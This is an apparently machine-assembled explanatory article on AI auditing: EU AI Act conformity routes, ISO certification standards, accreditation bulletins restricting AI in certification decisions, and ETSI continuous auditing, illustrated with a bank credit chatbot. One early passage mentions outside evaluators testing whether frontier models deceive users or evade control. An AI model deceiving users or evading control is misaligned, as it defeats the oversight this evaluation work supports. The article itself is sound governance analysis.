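# Which judgments in an AI audit should stay with a human

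## What an AI audit is and where it calls for judgment

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or uses it, against stated requirements, and it ends in a reported conclusion. The requirements can come from a statute, an international standard, a contract or a developer's own safety policy. The auditor may be an outside firm, a public body or the company's own staff. The basic steps are the same as in any other inspection. Someone decides what to examine, collects evidence, weighs it and signs the result.

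Software can now do much of the work of an AI audit. Programs collect logs and configuration records from live systems, AI agents attack a model to find its weak points, language models grade thousands of its answers, and other models draft the report. How much of this work can be automated without weakening the conclusion depends on the kind of audit and the stage at which a judgment is needed.

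### Four things that go by the name

The kind of AI audit with the most law behind it is the conformity assessment of high-risk systems under the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The term comes from product safety. The international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000 defines conformity assessment as a "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled" (ISO/IEC, 2020). Under the Act, those requirements concern risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, among other things. A provider, meaning whoever develops the system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, must complete the assessment before the system goes on sale.

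Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 assesses an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes by which it governs its AI work, rather than an individual AI system. A company can therefore hold the certificate and still ship a bad model. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), sets the rules for certifiers. They must be third parties, may not sell AI or risk-management consulting to the clients they certify, and may not carry out those clients' internal audits, even under another name. Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, an article that works through the audit of a fictional loan-scoring app, states that neither standard covers the assurance of an individual system, so neither can by itself provide the assurance that the AI Act demands.

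Bias audits of hiring tools are narrower. The best-known example is New York City's Local Law 144, which bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor's main task is to calculate the share of candidates in each sex and each racial or ethnic category whom the tool selects (or scores above the median), then divide it by the share in the category where it is highest. Employers must publish these impact ratios, but the law sets no ratio at which a tool fails.

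Outside evaluation of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, is the least settled of the four. Organisations such as METR, a research non-profit, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, test whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, and whether it deceives its users or evades control. They usually get access through an agreement with the developer, and they often judge the model against the developer's own published safety framework. A general-purpose model has no single intended use to test against, so the evaluation depends heavily on which dangers the evaluators think of.

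These audits differ in how much a rule-maker has decided in advance, which is the difference that matters for automation. New York's auditors get a formula, while frontier evaluators get very little guidance. The AI Act falls between the two, and is unusually explicit about when a company may judge its own system and when an outsider must do it.

### The two routes in the AI Act

*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written from inside the German accreditation body DAkkS, describes two ways an AI system can become high-risk. First, it may be a product, or the safety component of a product, that already needs a third-party check under existing EU safety law, as some medical devices and toys do. Second, its use may appear in the Act's Annex III, which lists stand-alone uses such as biometric identification, education, employment and law enforcement.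 An Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task.

Internal control, the lighter of the Act's two procedures, involves no independent assessor. Under *Annex VI*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system complies, and verifies that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. Hiring a consultancy to do this work would not make it an independent audit. In a draft guide to assessment schemes, numbered 17067, ISO/IEC (2025) classify work done by an external body as first-party assessment, the same as work by the provider's own staff, if the body acts on the provider's behalf and under its control.

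The second procedure runs through a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body assesses the quality management system and examines the technical documentation, with full access to the training, validation and test data where relevant. It may ask for more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests are unsatisfactory, the notified body must run adequate tests itself. It can demand access to the trained model and its parameters only by a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. It then issues a certificate or refuses one with detailed reasons, and later carries out periodic audits. The annex doesn't define "adequate" or "reasonable", so two competent notified bodies could test the same system to quite different depths.

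Providers find their route in the European Commission's *Article 43*. The table combines it with the dates now in force.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems (Annex III, point 1) | The provider or a notified body, at the provider's choice, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
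| Other stand-alone uses (Annex III, points 2 to 8), such as education, employment and credit scoring | The provider alone | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law (Annex I, Section A), such as medical devices and toys | Whoever assesses the product under that law | 2 August 2028 |

Harmonised standards are European technical standards, and a provider who follows them is presumed to comply. Common specifications are the Commission's substitute for these standards. Without either, a notified body must assess a biometric system. If the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority or an EU institution, a public market surveillance authority does the assessment instead.

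As the middle row of the table shows, biometric systems are the only stand-alone systems that ever need an outside assessor. Makers of software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers can put it on the market after assessing it themselves. The Commission can extend the notified-body route to these uses by delegated act, but it must consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

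For products, the AI requirements become part of the existing safety assessment. A manufacturer that is allowed to assess the product without a third party can still do so, but only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for products, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. EU legislators adopted it on 29 June 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, and it took effect on 27 July. According to the recitals in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the rules were delayed because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. Several papers on AI auditing still give the old August 2026 date. The enacted text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus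 on AI* (2026), postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which hold the classification rules, the requirements and the providers' duties. Article 43, which sets out the procedure, is in Section 5, so on paper the procedure already applies, although there are no binding requirements yet for anyone to check.

### From scope to signature

ISO and IEC divide any conformity assessment into a sequence of functions: selection, determination, review, decision and attestation. During selection, the assessor plans the work by choosing the requirements, samples and methods. Determination produces the evidence, and NIST, the US standards agency, includes testing, inspection and audit in the narrow sense in this function. Product certifiers use "evaluation" to mean selection and determination together, according to *Evaluation*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency (ERA).

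The remaining functions are easy to confuse, but the draft ISO/IEC guide defines each one separately. Review considers whether the selection and determination were suitable, adequate and effective, and what their results show about whether the requirements are met. Decision is the conclusion that someone has or has not demonstrated that the requirements are met. Attestation is issuing a statement based on that decision. The statement is a declaration if the provider issues it and a certification if a third party does. "Decision" first got its own entry in the 2020 edition of the vocabulary.

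AI auditors tend to use other names for the stages, which match ISO's closely but not exactly. Scoping, threat modeling and operationalization all belong to selection. Scoping means deciding which system, uses, people, requirements and period the audit covers. Threat modeling means working out who or what could cause harm through the system, how, and which of these routes to test. Operationalization means turning a written requirement into a measurement and a threshold for passing. Evidence gathering is determination. Interpretation is mostly review, though grading a single answer still counts as determination. Sign-off covers both the decision and the signed statement. ISO's vocabulary developed around manufactured goods, for which the standard often supplies both the test method and the pass mark. Such standards are late for AI, so auditors have to do this work themselves, whereas for a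 product such as a kettle a committee has already done it.

Suppose a bank puts a chatbot on its website to advise on credit. Customers describe their income and debts, and the chatbot tells them which loans they could probably get and whether to apply.

Scoping starts with a dispute over what the chatbot does. The bank maintains that it only explains products, but telling a customer that a loan is out of reach looks a lot like assessing creditworthiness, and Compact points out that the Act treats systems used for that purpose as high-risk. If the chatbot is high-risk, the provider assesses it under internal control, and an outside auditor takes part only if invited. Even once the chatbot is classified, no rule sets the system's boundaries. The auditor could examine only the language model, include the bank's instructions and the product database, or also cover the staff who take over when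 a conversation stalls. An audit of the model alone would miss a fault in the handover to staff.

In threat modeling, someone has to choose which dangers to spend the budget on. The chatbot might steer poor customers towards expensive loans, coach applicants to overstate their income, leak one customer's details to another, or encourage someone with a gambling problem to borrow again. Each danger needs its own tests. Compact's auditors accept that some risks will be left out, because the aim is to assess compliance with the chosen criteria.

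Operationalization often decides the result of an audit, even though it looks technical. An auditor could test the requirement that the chatbot must not disadvantage women by measuring the share of conversations in which it encourages the customer to apply. Suppose tests with otherwise identical customers give 62% for men and 55% for women. The gap of 7 percentage points is the statistical parity difference, a fairness metric that Compact suggests for its loan app. An auditor who had set the limit at 5 points would fail the chatbot. But the ratio of the two shares is about 0.89, which passes the "four-fifths" rule of thumb from US employment practice, under which a ratio below 0.8 signals a problem. Both measures are respectable, so whether the chatbot passes depends on which one the auditor uses.

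Much of the evidence gathering in an AI audit suits machines, but some of it calls for judgment. Compact recommends reperformance, which means feeding old applications through the system again and checking that the scores come out the same. This is simple enough with a scoring model, but a chatbot may word its reply differently each time, so the auditor has to decide what counts as the same answer. The auditor also has to decide whether simulated customers are close enough to real ones, who ramble, misremember their debts and leave halfway through.

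The auditor then has to interpret the results. If the 62% and 55% came from 400 conversations each, the standard error of the difference is √(0.62 × 0.38/400 + 0.55 × 0.45/400), or about 3.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 13.8 points. The true gap could be trivial or about twice what the auditor measured. Reading the transcripts might show that the chatbot more often tells women to speak to an adviser first. More conversations would narrow the interval, but the auditor would still have to judge whether that is prudent advice or discouragement.

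At sign-off, someone has to reach a yes-or-no decision from evidence that comes in degrees. A notified body can attach conditions to a certificate, but it must issue or refuse one, and a bank assessing itself must decide whether to declare compliance. Each has to judge how much doubt can remain when it concludes that "the requirements are met", and neither annex gives a figure. Compact advises reporting only whether the system met the criteria at the time of the assessment, without suggesting certainty about its future behaviour.

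### Validity, and three reasons for keeping a person

Validity is the degree to which an audit's evidence supports the conclusion drawn from it, so the same tests can be valid grounds for one conclusion and poor grounds for another. The 800 simulated conversations strongly support the conclusion that the chatbot encouraged men more often in these tests. They provide weaker support for the conclusion that it puts the bank's real female customers at a disadvantage. If the conversations were all in English, they provide hardly any support for a conclusion about customers who write in Turkish. An auditor can raise validity by gathering more evidence or by claiming less.

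An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs, can be consistent without being valid, because it may give each transcript the same grade on two runs and be wrong both times. A person's signature on a conclusion doesn't make it better supported. People also reduce validity when they tire after hundreds of transcripts or test only the threats they already know, so a fair test of automation at any stage compares it with the people who would otherwise do the work.

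Arguments for keeping a person in the audit tend to conflate three reasons. One is that the person judges better. Experiments can check this factual claim task by task, and it may be true for threat modeling but false for grading transcripts. It may also stop being true as models improve.

Accountability does not depend on accuracy. Unlike a program, a person or their firm can lose a licence, pay damages or face questions in court. ISO/IEC's rules for certifiers, for example, require a certification body to show insurance or equivalent cover for injury, property damage and financial loss, in an amount proportionate to its clients' turnover. A person could accept that the LLM judge grades better than any human and still want a firm with such cover behind the certificate.

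The remaining reason to leave a judgment to a person is that the law may require it. Such a requirement determines what an auditor may do today, but it isn't evidence about who judges better, and legislators can change it. Some rules also require less human involvement than people assume. Annexes VI and VII place their duties on the provider and the notified body, which are normally organisations, and neither annex lists a step that a person must perform. Accreditation rules are more specific about who decides.

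Where a person belongs in the audit depends on which of these reasons applies. If the reason is that humans have better judgment, experts belong wherever machines do worst, which may be early on, when choosing which threats to consider. If the reason is accountability, the person belongs at the end and needs to know enough about the work to answer for it.

Four views on how to divide audit work between people and machines have serious defenders. The most traditional is that a qualified person must decide and answer for the result, whatever tools helped prepare the decision. The second is that people should set the criteria and machines should do the assessing, if possible through continuous auditing, the repeated automatic measurement of a live system. The third divides the work by task, so that machines do some tasks alone, propose answers in others for a person to decide, and have no part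 in the rest. The fourth comes from sceptics of human review, who argue that people who check a machine's output often approve it without really checking, so their presence gives false assurance.

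## The view that a qualified person must decide and answer for the result

Accreditation bodies, audit regulators and many professional bodies hold the most traditional of the four views, that a qualified person must decide and answer for the result. They don't object to AI itself. Rosam (2024) points out in *Use of AI in third-party certification processes* that in 2023 the International Accreditation Forum, then the worldwide association of accreditation bodies, listed AI among the technologies auditors may use, along with drones and smartphones.

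At a panel on medical-device certification in May 2026, the lawyer Erik Vollebregt said that the law on notified bodies still qualifies people rather than AI models, so the human should decide as well as be in the loop (Al-Faruque, 2026, in *Euro Convergence*).

### Context, independence and someone to answer

Auditors need context because written requirements alone rarely settle a case. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, an audit must include interviews and observation as well as document review. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist that India's accreditation board for certifiers issued in April 2026, reproduces the clauses. An auditor at the bank with the credit chatbot might ask the staff who take over stalled conversations what they do, and hear something that isn't in the written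 procedure. If the bank disputes the finding, the audit team leader must try to resolve the dispute and record anything left unresolved. On this view, software can search the documents, but a person has to decide which of two honest accounts to believe and how much the difference matters.

Independence protects the decision from people who have a stake in it. Auditors who have spent a week with a client may not want to reopen their own findings, so having someone else decide gives the certifier another chance to catch a mistake. Software has no personal ties to the client, but using it can still defeat this safeguard. If one model grades the evidence and then reviews its own grades, the review will probably repeat its errors.

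Someone must also be able to explain the result and face the consequences if it is wrong. A client who doesn't get a certificate can appeal. Under 17021-1, the people who handle the appeal must be different from both the auditors and the people who made the decision, so they need someone to question. At the panel in Lisbon, an audience member asked who would be liable if a manufacturer used AI to write its documents, the notified body missed an error and the device then did harm. Vollebregt answered that the human who decided what went into the submission was responsible. Sebastian Fischer of TÜV SÜD, a German notified body, agreed and said that AI was no excuse to become lazy.

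Accountability alone doesn't require a human decision, though. Under 17021-1, the certification body must be a legal entity that others can hold responsible for its work. In principle, it could let software decide and pay for the errors, as it would for those of a faulty instrument. Defenders of the human decision must also argue that a firm can explain, defend or correct a decision only if someone inside it understood the reasons at the time. This is plausible, but it also counts against a person signing without understanding those reasons.

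### What the certification standards require

ISO/IEC 17065 governs bodies that certify products, processes and services, so it is the standard most likely to apply to a certificate for an individual AI system. PJLA's *ISO/IEC 17065:2012 Working Document* (2024), a checklist from an American accreditation body, turns the standard's clauses into questions for assessors. The certifier assigns staff to each evaluation task it carries out itself. At least one person who took no part in the evaluation then reviews all the information and results, and at least one person or a committee, also uninvolved in the evaluation, makes the certification decision. The same person may review and decide at the same time, so certification requires at least two people, one to evaluate and another to review and decide.

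Unless they are a committee member, the person who decides must be employed by, or under contract with, the certifier or an entity under its control. The certificate must carry the signature "or other defined authorization" of whoever has that responsibility. An electronic approval could therefore be enough if the certifier has defined it and assigned it to someone.

This is still the 2012 edition, but a replacement is close. DIN's *Conformity assessment* (2026) shows that the German standards body put the final draft out for comment from August until 28 October 2026. The revision is unlikely to change who decides. JSA's *令和8年度 第2回ISO上層委員会 報告会* (2026), a July briefing by the Japanese Standards Association, lists its scope as updated terms, updated references and some common text, with nothing on AI.

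ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a similar separation for management systems, including the AI management systems that companies certify under ISO/IEC 42001. The people or committees who grant, refuse, renew or withdraw a certificate must be different from those who carried out the audit. Before most of these decisions, the certifier must conduct an "effective review" to check that the audit team provided enough information, that the client has corrected any major failures to meet the standard, and that the client's plans for correcting minor ones are acceptable.

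The separation is looser once a client has its certificate. Certification normally runs for three years, with surveillance audits in the first and second. After a surveillance audit, the certifier may keep the certificate in force on the audit team leader's positive conclusion, with no independent review or decision, so for much of the certificate's life one person may both audit the client and judge the result. This is allowed only if the leader must report anything serious enough to threaten the certificate, so that other competent staff can review it, and the certifier monitors its auditors' reporting.

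ISO/IEC 42006 adds competence rules for certifying AI management systems. An auditor needs:

- an education equivalent to university level
- four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems
- 24 hours of training in auditing
- at least ten days of auditing, or three management system audits, within the past five years
- continuing professional development

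The audit team must also know the client's sector, the law that applies to AI, and methods for assessing risk, impact and bias. Some of this knowledge can be spread across the team, since few people have all of it.

No AI model could satisfy that list as written, however well it audited. The criteria serve as indirect evidence of a person's ability, because people can't easily prove their judgment in advance. The list supports Vollebregt's description of the law.

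The five criteria also apply less strictly to the person who makes the certification decision. The main text of 42006 extends them to the staff who review audit reports and make certification decisions, but a note allows the decider to have more general knowledge and to meet none of the criteria listed after the education requirement, as long as someone else reviewed the report. A person who has never audited an AI system can therefore make the decision, relying on a reviewer's expertise. This may be a sensible division of labour in a large firm, but it is harder to reconcile with the argument that the decider should be the one who can explain the decision.

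Two other clauses in NABCB's checklist matter for automation. One prohibits outsourcing for certification under ISO/IEC 42001, but it doesn't specify whether renting an AI tool from an outside company counts as outsourcing or as buying equipment. The other requires certifiers to calculate a total audit time from set rules. They may divide this time among the team but may not reduce it, so a certifier whose software reads the documents in minutes would still have to spend the remaining hours on the audit.

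### Notified bodies under the AI Act

The AI Act's own conditions for notified bodies have applied since August 2025, and the Digital Omnibus did not postpone them. Under Article 31, a notified body must be independent of the provider it assesses. Its senior managers and assessment staff may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. It must have permanently available staff with administrative, technical, legal and scientific skills, who know the relevant types of AI, the data involved and the Act's requirements. It also needs enough expertise of its own to evaluate outsiders' work for it. Under Article 33 it remains fully responsible for its subcontractors, and Article 44 provides for appeals against its decisions.

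These articles require competent people to be available, but they don't reserve the decision for any of them. Unlike 17065, they also don't require the decider to be someone other than the assessor. EU medical-device law is stricter. Under Annex VII of the Medical Device Regulation, the staff with overall responsibility for final reviews and certification decisions must be the notified body's own employees, not external experts or subcontractors.

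Accreditation closes much of this gap. A body that applies for designation under the AI Act can prove its competence with an accreditation certificate, and it must then keep to the standard behind that certificate. But it may submit other documents instead. None of these rules applies to a provider that assesses its own system under internal control, as the makers of most stand-alone high-risk systems will. Such a provider must sign a declaration of conformity that gives the signatory's name and function, but the Act doesn't require the signatory to be independent or to know anything about AI.

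### What UKAS and DAkkS let AI do

The British and German accreditation bodies have been the most explicit about certifiers' own use of AI. UKAS, the British body, published first, in June 2025. Its bulletin, *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment*, covers an AI tool's whole working life.

Before using a tool, a certifier should make someone responsible for deciding that it is fit for purpose, assess its possible effects on people, and validate it by a documented procedure. Staff who use the tool should be able to recognise an unexpected output and judge how much it matters. If the tool gives questionable results, the certifier should stop using it and work out which earlier assessments it may have affected, telling clients and recalling work where necessary. The certifier should publish how it uses AI and how it checked the outputs. Clients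 should be able to complain about an output they think is wrong, and someone not previously involved in the matter should decide the complaint.

UKAS did not address the final decision in its 2025 bulletin. It asks certifiers to manage the risk of over-reliance, but mentions a human in the loop only in a note, as one possible measure alongside training and monitoring.

UKAS and DAkkS's joint bulletin of March 2026, *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment*, is firmer. It requires a certifier that adopts AI to notify its accreditation body, describing the system, where in the process it works and how far the certifier relies on it. The bulletin distinguishes three degrees of reliance.

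| Degree of reliance | Example | What UKAS and DAkkS expect |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative support | Translating routine emails | Protect confidentiality and keep the tool away from technical documents |
| Advice or decision support | Translating or reviewing technical documents that serve as evidence | Validate the tool, train competent staff and counter automation bias |
| Delegated decision | Concluding that the requirements are met | Not permitted under current accreditation frameworks |

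The stricter expectations begin as early as translation, because a mistranslated test report can change the evidence without anyone noticing. A certifier therefore has to sort its tools by how their output is used, even when the same software also translates emails, where a mistake only wastes time.

UKAS and DAkkS bar AI from taking over "the review and decision function", so it may assist a reviewer but not replace one. Where a standard gives the certification decision to a competent person, they treat this as a strict boundary, whatever the system's technical specifications. DAkkS's own announcement mentions only final decisions on conformity, which could lead a certifier to overlook the limit on review.

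Neither bulletin adds requirements, and UKAS's short guide to them, *Understanding AI in accredited conformity assessment* (2026), repeats this. The ban on delegation is therefore only as strong as the underlying standards. For product certification, 17065 clearly requires a person for both the review and the decision. For management systems, 17021-1 assigns the decision to persons or committees, but its clause on the "effective review" doesn't specify who carries it out. ISO/IEC 42006 partly fills this gap for AI management systems by setting competence rules for the "personnel" who review reports. At surveillance audits, a certifier may skip the independent review and decision, so the audit team leader is the only person AI could replace.

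### The ISO committee and the revised ISO/IEC 17024

The standards in this family come from CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment. George Anastasopoulos, a manager at the accreditation body PJLA, wrote *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Conformity Assessment* (2026), whose title describes it as the committee's perspective. Anastasopoulos argues that AI is already under control because the standards regulate responsibility, competence and impartiality whatever the technology. On this view, a certifier is as responsible when it uses AI as when it uses a thermometer.

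The fullest treatment of AI is in ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for bodies that certify people, such as welders or auditors. It doesn't cover the certification of AI systems, but it is the first of these standards with a clause on how certifiers may use AI. The text that ISO circulated for comment, ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2025), contains six duties. The certifier must:

- verify, manage and monitor the AI
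- validate its outcomes with subject experts
- ensure that staff are competent to use and oversee it
- provide human oversight
- demonstrate that its use is valid, reliable and fair
- disclose it to people who interact with it, and obtain their acknowledgement

A separate clause of the draft forbids the certifier to delegate its decisions on certification.

The finished edition came out on 31 March 2026. The foreword to ISO's *Conformity assessment — General requirements for bodies operating certification of persons* (2026) lists the new AI clause among the main changes, and a note to the definitions allows AI to supervise examinations if it meets the standard's requirements. ISO (2026) summarises the new duties as monitoring and validating the AI's output, keeping appropriate human oversight and ensuring competence. *ISO/IEC 17024:2026* (Melconian, 2026) reports that the American accreditation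 body ANAB has set 31 March 2029 as its final deadline for certifiers to adapt.

Anastasopoulos reads the oversight duty to mean that "human authority must remain decisive". The draft's wording is weaker, requiring the certifier to "provide human oversight of AI". Someone who watches a dashboard and can stop the system provides a kind of oversight without deciding any individual case. Only the clause against delegation can support the stronger reading, and it places the decision with the certification body, which is an organisation rather than a person.

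The committee's draft guide to assessment schemes, as Anastasopoulos describes it, also covers assessments that software carries out alone. It treats those who design, deploy or operate a fully automated tool as indirectly performing the assessment, so that responsibility can be traced back to them. This can coexist with the British and German ban, despite some tension between them, because a scheme may rely on a company's assessment of its own product and need not involve accredited certifiers, who have less freedom.

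Some accreditation bodies want more personal accountability. JSA reports a discussion about extending the system to legal compliance audits, assurance of company disclosures and ratings, partly because law and accountancy firms are moving into the market. Such work can lead to legal penalties, so it would require an identified accountable manager, formal registration of auditors and a common code of ethics. These requirements are still only planned, which suggests that current certification rules rely heavily on the firm instead of the individual.

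### Two laws that people often misread

Article 14 of the AI Act covers human involvement in the use of a system, and Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers human involvement in decisions about individuals. Neither specifies who must perform an audit, although people often cite them to argue that the law already requires a human auditor.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Those people should be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An auditor has to check that a system meets these requirements, and could use software to do so without breaching Article 14. The article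 would apply to the auditor's own tool only if that tool were high-risk, and auditing is not among the uses listed in Annex III. The Digital Omnibus postponed Article 14 along with other requirements.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives individuals the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, consent and specific laws. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. A borrower whom a bank rejects automatically may invoke this right, but the bank can't invoke it against a certifier that fails the bank's chatbot, because a company is not an individual and the certificate concerns a product.

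The two laws can apply to assessors when they certify people. A person who fails an automatically graded professional examination has a good deal at stake, so Article 22 may apply. Some AI tools for grading or supervising examinations are also high-risk under the AI Act, and a certifier that uses one would need to arrange human oversight of it. This may be one reason the standard for certifying people was the first to get its own clause on AI.

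### Financial audit and California's cybersecurity audits

Financial audits have had a named, responsible individual for much longer. Under International Standard on Auditing 220, issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), the engagement partner has overall responsibility for the quality of an audit. The current version applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2022. The partner must be involved enough throughout the audit to have a basis for determining whether the team's significant judgments and conclusions are appropriate. The accompanying guidance explicitly warns of automation bias.

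The standard also partly specifies what the partner must read. The partner must review the audit files on significant matters and significant judgments, including difficult or contentious ones, and anything else that seems relevant to the partner's responsibilities. Before dating the report, the partner must be satisfied, from the files and discussion with the team, that the evidence is sufficient. The partner doesn't have to read everything, but if an AI tool flags 40 unusual payments and the team dismisses 39, the partner should at least read the reasoning for any dismissal that was a significant judgment. ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 17065 have no equally specific instruction for the person who decides.

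In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) likewise makes the engagement partner responsible for the audit and for supervising the team. Its amendments on technology-assisted analysis, which apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, clarify what auditors must do when software analyses a company's electronic data, such as evaluating whether the data is reliable. The amendments do not change who is responsible. The PCAOB can also bar an individual from working for the firms it oversees.

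In June 2025 Britain's regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, published guidance on AI in audit, intended to support firms rather than set new rules. An accompanying review found that the six largest firms were not formally monitoring how their automated tools affected audit quality. So firms can have a responsible partner on every audit and still not know whether the tools make those audits better. In Britain the partner signs the report in their own name on the firm's behalf, while in the United States the firm signs and discloses the partner's name in a separate filing.

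A newer example is the set of cybersecurity audit rules from California's privacy regulator, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The largest businesses they cover must complete their first audit report by 1 April 2028. These audits examine a company's security programme, not its AI systems as such, but the rules show how a regulator using power delegated by a legislature now writes an audit rule from scratch. The auditor must be a qualified, objective and independent professional who follows the accepted standards of the profession. A company may use an internal auditor if that auditor reports to an executive who isn't directly responsible for cybersecurity.

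The auditor must base the findings on specific evidence, such as documents, tests and interviews, and not primarily on management's assertions. The highest-ranking auditor then signs a statement that the review was independent and the judgment impartial. These rules guard well against an auditor who believes everything the client says, but they don't address one who accepts a program's output without checking it, since that output is evidence and not an assertion by management.

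### How much the person must examine

All these rules put a responsible person or firm near the end of the process, but few specify how much of the evidence that person has to see. Under 17065, the decider must base the decision on all the information related to the evaluation and its review, but someone else can condense that information first. Under 17021-1, the decider on an initial certification must receive at least the audit report, comments on any failures, confirmation of the application details and the audit's objectives, and a recommendation. The certifier could meet that minimum without sending the decider any interview notes or test results. The rules on audit time cover the audit team and set no minimum time for reviewing or deciding.

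This gap existed before AI, and it was tolerable as long as another competent person had written the report. It matters more if software gathered the evidence, graded it and drafted the text, especially since reviewers in experiments tended to defer to machines. At the Lisbon panel, Fischer set a stricter standard than the rules do. According to Al-Faruque, he wanted people to base their decisions on the documentation itself rather than on an AI model's summary. Fischer's employer uses its in-house AI system for simple tasks such as checking that a file is complete, comparing blocks of text and finding references to standards. If a person had to read every document behind every decision, AI could still save time on these tasks, but much less on the assessment itself.

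Certifiers seem unsure what will count as an adequate record of human oversight. Two of the audience questions listed on the webinar page for ANAB's *AI and the Revised ISO/IEC 17024* are about how to document it. Another participant asked whether experts would have to mark up each examination question they reviewed, or whether a general note in the minutes would do. Those records could reflect very different amounts of work, from a week of review to a five-minute agenda item. UKAS plans to add case studies to the joint bulletin, which may clarify what is enough.

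Suppose an accredited certifier examines the bank's chatbot under 17065. An AI tool, which the certifier has validated and reported to its accreditation body, runs 800 simulated conversations, grades them and drafts the report. The auditor assigned to the evaluation reads 20 of the transcripts and finds nothing wrong. A colleague who took no part in the evaluation reviews the report, makes the certification decision in the same sitting and signs the certificate. Each person the standard requires has done something, and a person formally made the decision. Neither the standard nor either bulletin sets a minimum number of transcripts for the auditor to read.

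## The view that people should set the criteria and machines should do the assessing

Defenders of the second view would fix that certificate by having people decide beforehand what the chatbot must achieve and how to measure it, not by making the auditor read more than 20 transcripts. Software would then run the measurements whenever the chatbot changes, compare the results with the limits and report whether the chatbot still complies. Some standards writers and engineers hold this view, and the US government already vets cloud services partly this way.

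### The case for automation

An audit describes the system as the auditor examined it, and the provider may change it the following week. ETSI (2026), a European standards organisation, argued when it launched its specification for continuous auditing that audits at a single point in time are "no longer sufficient" for AI systems that evolve through updates, retraining and new data. A chatbot that changes every week would go through about 50 versions between yearly surveillance audits.

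Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, describe how this could go wrong without anyone obviously breaking a rule. A company assesses an advisory chatbot at launch. Three weeks later, its engineers rebuild the index of documents the chatbot uses to answer questions, and the share of answers with invented content rises from 4% to 9%. The AI Act requires a new assessment only after a "substantial modification", and the model itself has not changed, so nobody repeats the assessment.

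The size of AI systems also makes them hard to assess by hand. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, point out that one system may combine dozens of models, many from outside suppliers, and that people who check everything by hand are likely to finish after the system has changed again. This is a strong argument for letting software collect evidence and repeat tests, but a weaker one for letting it choose the tests, since people can often choose them once and reuse them.

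A declared test also gives the client something definite to dispute. If an auditor judges by impression whether a bank's credit chatbot treats women acceptably, the bank can object but can't rerun the judgment. If the rule is that the chatbot's rate of encouraging men may not exceed its rate for women by more than 5 percentage points, the bank can repeat the conversations, check the arithmetic or argue that 5 is the wrong limit. The same rule applies to the bank's competitors, whichever auditor they get. Two good auditors may explain their impressions and still read the same transcript differently, and it is hard to show that either made a mistake.

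### ETSI's method, from A0 to A5

The fullest version of the idea is ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008), a voluntary technical specification published in January 2026. As Paul and Nandy note, it is not a harmonised standard, so a provider who follows it gets no presumption of compliance with the AI Act. ETSI presents it as one way to meet the Act's requirements and expects future harmonised standards to call for something similar.

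The method has six phases. One of ETSI's examples, an assistant that summarises customer support tickets and drafts replies, shows how they fit together. The main danger is that it copies names, email addresses or phone numbers into its summaries or logs.

Phase A0, scoping, comes before the automated process. The company collects every requirement that applies to the system, from laws and standards to contracts and its own policies. Where these conflict, the law takes precedence over harmonised standards, which take precedence over industry practice and internal policy. ETSI makes this work a standing task of the organisation, rather than part of a single engagement as in a traditional audit. For the ticket assistant, the compliance team combines an article of the GDPR with one from the AI Act into a single aim of keeping readable personal data out of the outputs and logs.

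In A1, operationalization, people turn that aim into something a program can check. They name the qualities at stake (here privacy and accountability), list the risks, write requirements that address them, and choose metrics and methods of measurement. The metric in the example is the share of outputs and log entries in which a scanner detects personal data, with an upper limit of 0.5%. The scan runs every week and whenever the company deploys a new version. ETSI requires the company to justify each limit by the system's intended use, setting and risk class, and to identify the sources of uncertainty in its measurements, including any AI inside the testing tool.

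All these choices go into one machine-readable document, the operationalization specification, which also configures the software. Stakeholders formally review and approve it before the assessments begin, and again only if the system, its data or the requirements change significantly. ETSI defines a stakeholder as any person or organisation with an interest in the system. That could include the customers whose data might leak, but ETSI doesn't specify whose approval is required.

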